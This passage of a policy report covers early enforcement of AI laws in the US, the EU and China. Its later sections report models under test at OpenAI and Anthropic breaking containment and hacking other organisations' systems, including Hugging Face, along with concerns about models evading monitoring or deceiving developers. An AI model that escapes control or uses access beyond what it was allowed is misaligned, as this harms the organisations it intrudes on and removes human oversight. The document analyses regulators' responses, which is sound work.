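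The FTC had shown how this could work in September 2024, when it announced five AI cases at once under its existing powers. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 over claims that its service could replace a human lawyer. Three other businesses had sold people online shops that AI would supposedly make profitable. The FTC accused all four of misleading their own customers, a long-established kind of case.

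The fifth case was against Rytr, and the FTC later set aside its order against the company. The FTC had objected that Rytr's tool could write detailed reviews not based on the user's experience, so the harm depended on what users did with them. Two of the five commissioners voted against the case, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, was the FTC's chair by the time it set the order aside. An enforcer can extend an old law to new conduct, but its successors can easily undo the result, particularly when no court has approved it.

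The Texas attorney general also prefers to use an older law. In September 2024, before the AI Act existed, the office settled with Pieces Technologies over claims about the accuracy of its software, which summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had to explain how it measured accuracy and tell customers about the software's training data, intended use and known limitations. Driscoll points out that these terms closely match the information the attorney general can now demand under the AI Act. The office has since opened investigations of Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio over chatbots allegedly marketed to children as mental health tools. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes suits against Netflix, and against Meta and WhatsApp, within days of each other in May 2026, all under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

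That Act does not require the kind of proof of intent that the AI law does. An attorney general who can use either law would need a special reason to choose the newer one, which may be the main reason nobody has used it. But when attorneys general rely on the older Act, duties found only in AI laws, such as testing for bias or explaining an automated decision, go unexamined, because a company can neglect them without deceiving anyone.

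### Intimate images and quick removal

The Take It Down Act went from passage to enforcement faster than any other AI-related law in the United States. Congress passed it in 2025 to address intimate images posted without consent, including fakes made with AI. Publishing such an image became a crime as soon as the president signed the Act. Federal prosecutors have since brought criminal cases and seized website domains, so the first enforcement actions under the Act, as usually defined, were criminal.

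Platforms had a year longer to prepare. Since 19 May 2026 they must give people a way to report an intimate image and must remove it, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website that day. It had already written to fifteen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. On 20 May it sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America.

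Violations of this law are much easier to find than bias in hiring software. The victim knows when they asked for the image's removal and can see whether it is still there two days later, so the FTC doesn't need access to the company's systems or an expert on algorithms. The FTC can also ask a court for civil penalties, as it does in COPPA cases.

Even so, the FTC does not seem to have sued a platform by early December, more than six months after the duties began. The agency took less time than that to bring its first COPPA charge, but more to obtain its first COPPA penalties. Platforms may also be removing the images, which would leave less to sue over. The FTC has not published figures that would show whether they are.

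China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, relies on removal on a much larger scale. In June 2025 it reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots, and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. The targets included tools for undressing people in photos and for cloning voices without permission. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have also required labels on AI-generated content. In such a campaign the regulator can act within weeks, with no cure period and little prospect of a court challenge, but other companies can learn little from announced totals about what the regulator prohibits.

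## How is the first test of laws on advanced AI models going?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The incidents gave regulators an early chance to use a few laws aimed at the companies that build the most capable models. By early December the European Commission had questioned both companies and California had subpoenaed OpenAI, but it seems nobody had brought a charge or imposed a fine under any of these laws.

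### The Commission's route to a fine

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025. Providers must document each model, share certain information with the authorities and with businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model may pose "systemic risks" of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control, its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

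Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk duties did not change these dates.

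| Power | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | It needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do it | The answers were not enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request a fix, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |
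| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent |

The Commission's AI Office does this work. Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to begin with informal talks, called "technical compliance dialogues", and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. It doesn't have to take every step in the table. A company can face a fine just for ignoring a request for information or answering it inaccurately.

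Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. It must also show that the company was at fault, a step that Luxembourg's regulator missed in its case against Amazon. The company can then appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Only the Commission enforces these duties, so a company can't argue, as OpenAI did in Italy, that another country's regulator should have had the case.

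### Two rounds of questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security (including whether models run in environments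 they cannot break out of), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The second round concerned the summer's incidents. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. The European Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked the companies about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment and security as a result. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, contributed questions. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk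 (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. That was still its position on 6 December.

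| Date in 2026 | Event | Official or reported? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Commission's powers begin | Official |
| 24 August | First requests, to several providers | Use of the powers official; date from a lawyer for providers |
| 9 October | Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control | Official |
| By mid-October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | Reported at first; official since 25 November |
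| December or January | Formal proceedings against both | Reported only |

The Act's rules on general-purpose models have not yet produced a first enforcement action, by the definition applied to the older laws. The Commission describes its work so far as its "first enforcement actions", but a request for information involves no accusation. Opening proceedings would not count either. Under the Digital Services Act, the step that counted was the Commission's preliminary findings, which came seven months after it opened its case against X.

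The wait has lasted 16 months counting from when the duties began, which is longer than the 11-month median for the older laws, but only four months counting from when anyone could enforce them. The shorter count is fairer to the Commission, but it leaves out the year in which the public had a law that nobody could enforce.

The AI Office has more staff than most of the earlier enforcers had. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe, put the total at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The FTC ran its children's privacy work with about a quarter of that number. Even so, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow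 up the requests with every available step, up to market removal and fines. Uuk reports that they also made a point that seems more practical, which is that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU needs people who can check those declarations.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The Commission's main legal problem is that both incidents happened during testing, before the companies put the models on the EU market. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before release.

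Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also said it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the interview, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

An unnamed Commission official replied to Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which has customers in the EU and which OpenAI's agent had hacked. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

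The comparison fits the text poorly. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of business. A model that breaks into another company's servers has an effect on the market, but nobody has supplied it to anyone. "Putting into service" doesn't fit either, because it means supplying a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the break-in.

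The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exception probably does not help the Commission when a company's model gets out of a sealed test environment by accident. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data about it. A hospital trial of a medical tool fits that definition.

A better reply relies on the duty to assess risks. Article 55 covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans seem to have been making a similar point when they told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support this reading, because they count a model's life from the start of its main training run,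 long before release. If a company later released the model that escaped, the Commission could argue that the duty to assess its risks had already applied during the tests. If the company never released it, there would be no marketed model for the duty to apply to, and Scannell's argument would be much stronger.

Some incidents may also fall outside the exemption in Article 2(8), which protects only testing before release. It doesn't apply when a company tests a model it already sells. The Commission asked about every breach of containment, not just the two that made the news, and the answers could include one that happened during such a test. That would let the Commission avoid the hardest question in its first case, much as it did with X.

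Scannell's other remark, that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests, could support either side. It may mean that legislators should amend the Act and that the Commission should not stretch it. The US Supreme Court took that approach to the FTC's refund powers in *AMG*. The EU's Court of Justice tends to give more weight to a law's purpose, and a rule meant to prevent loss of control would serve that purpose badly if it did not cover an actual loss of control. Even if the Court sided with the Commission, a company that had sensible reasons to think the Act did not cover its tests could still argue that it was not negligent.

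None of this is before a judge. Both companies have replied to the requests, and Euractiv reported earlier that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. A company can notify an authority out of caution without conceding anything, but arguing later that the Act did not apply to the incident may be awkward. The case could end without a ruling if the Commission settles for binding commitments. The exemption would then mean whatever the Commission had persuaded two companies to accept, as with the FTC's early readings of "actual knowledge" in children's privacy cases.

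### California makes companies keep their own rules

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of models. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

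Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, a gap that proved expensive in Illinois. If a court counted an incident as one violation, the maximum penalty would be 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with these duties, whereas the EU could fine the same company 3%.

Companies in California would find it harder to rely on the argument about testing. SB 53 requires the framework to cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, so the developer's duties begin well before the public can use the model.

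The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as its first with "high" capability in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage, for any model at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests suggested that this model lacked that ability, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. No lawsuit seems to have followed.

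The allegation shows the difficulty of a law that tells companies to obey rules they write themselves. A clear promise gives the state a clear standard to enforce, as Toysmart's did for the FTC. But a company whose wording has been used against it has a reason to write the next version more loosely. SB 53 limits this a little by requiring a company to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons. It also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI would presumably argue that it read an ambiguous sentence reasonably and in good faith.

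### The subpoena to OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, to get more details about its models' security and risks. Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well.

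The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models, alongside wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with "California laws". It does not tie the investigation to one law, so the inquiry could involve SB 53 as well as older statutes such as the Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general seek penalties for almost any unlawful business practice.

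SB 53's duty to report incidents might not cover a model that broke into another company's systems and hurt nobody. A company has 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state would find it easier to compare what OpenAI did with what it promised in its published framework, and the subpoena should produce the evidence for that.

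Others are using laws that don't mention AI. A non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that the breach of Hugging Face violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Axios. Eight other states have sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. Courts may therefore rule on a rogue AI agent before they rule on SB 53, which had been in force for eleven months by early December with no known case.

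### New York joins in January

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can't apply to anything that happened in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that made it similar to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans.

New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also sets up an office to oversee AI developers and publish yearly reports, housed in the state's Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general, who has a new unit for AI, can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a company fails to report or makes false statements. Even the higher maximum is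 small next to these companies' revenue.

An office with its own staff could matter more than the size of the penalties. Few members of the public could tell that a model had escaped from a test, so a regulator that waited for complaints, as New York City did with hiring software, would probably receive none.

### What happens to companies that report on themselves

These inquiries began with the companies' own disclosures. Regulators could check a children's website or a phone's sign-up screens for themselves, but they can't watch a test inside an AI laboratory. An organisation that a model breaks into may notice the intrusion but be unable to tell whose model did it.

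This gives companies a reason not to disclose incidents. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $5 million in legal fees and lost business, while hiding it would cost $50 million if it came out later. A company that cared only about money would disclose only if it saw at least a 10% chance that someone else would reveal the incident. Each subpoena that follows a voluntary disclosure raises the cost of disclosing. Companies can also investigate less thoroughly or publish fewer details without hiding an incident outright.

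Bot Mutiny reports that experts on the EU's Scientific Panel have already raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported. Investigating only companies that report their own incidents would make underreporting worse, and would repeat New York City's mistake of checking only employers that had published audits. But regulators could hardly ignore a break-in just because the company responsible had admitted it. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered also did not answer the Commission's questions, so formal requests were probably needed to learn more.

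Regulators can encourage companies to report incidents by reducing penalties for those that are candid, as the German authority did with the chat service Knuddels. They can also make concealment riskier by increasing the chance that a hidden incident will come out. The Commission has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and SB 53 protects employees who come forward.

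The first decisions will influence whether other companies disclose their own incidents. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic for the escapes and gives no visible credit for disclosing them, other companies have a reason to keep quiet. If it punishes a company more heavily for concealing an escape than for the escape itself, as the US health department did with Cignet's refusal to cooperate, they have a reason to report. But the Commission can do that only if it learns of an incident that a company has concealed.
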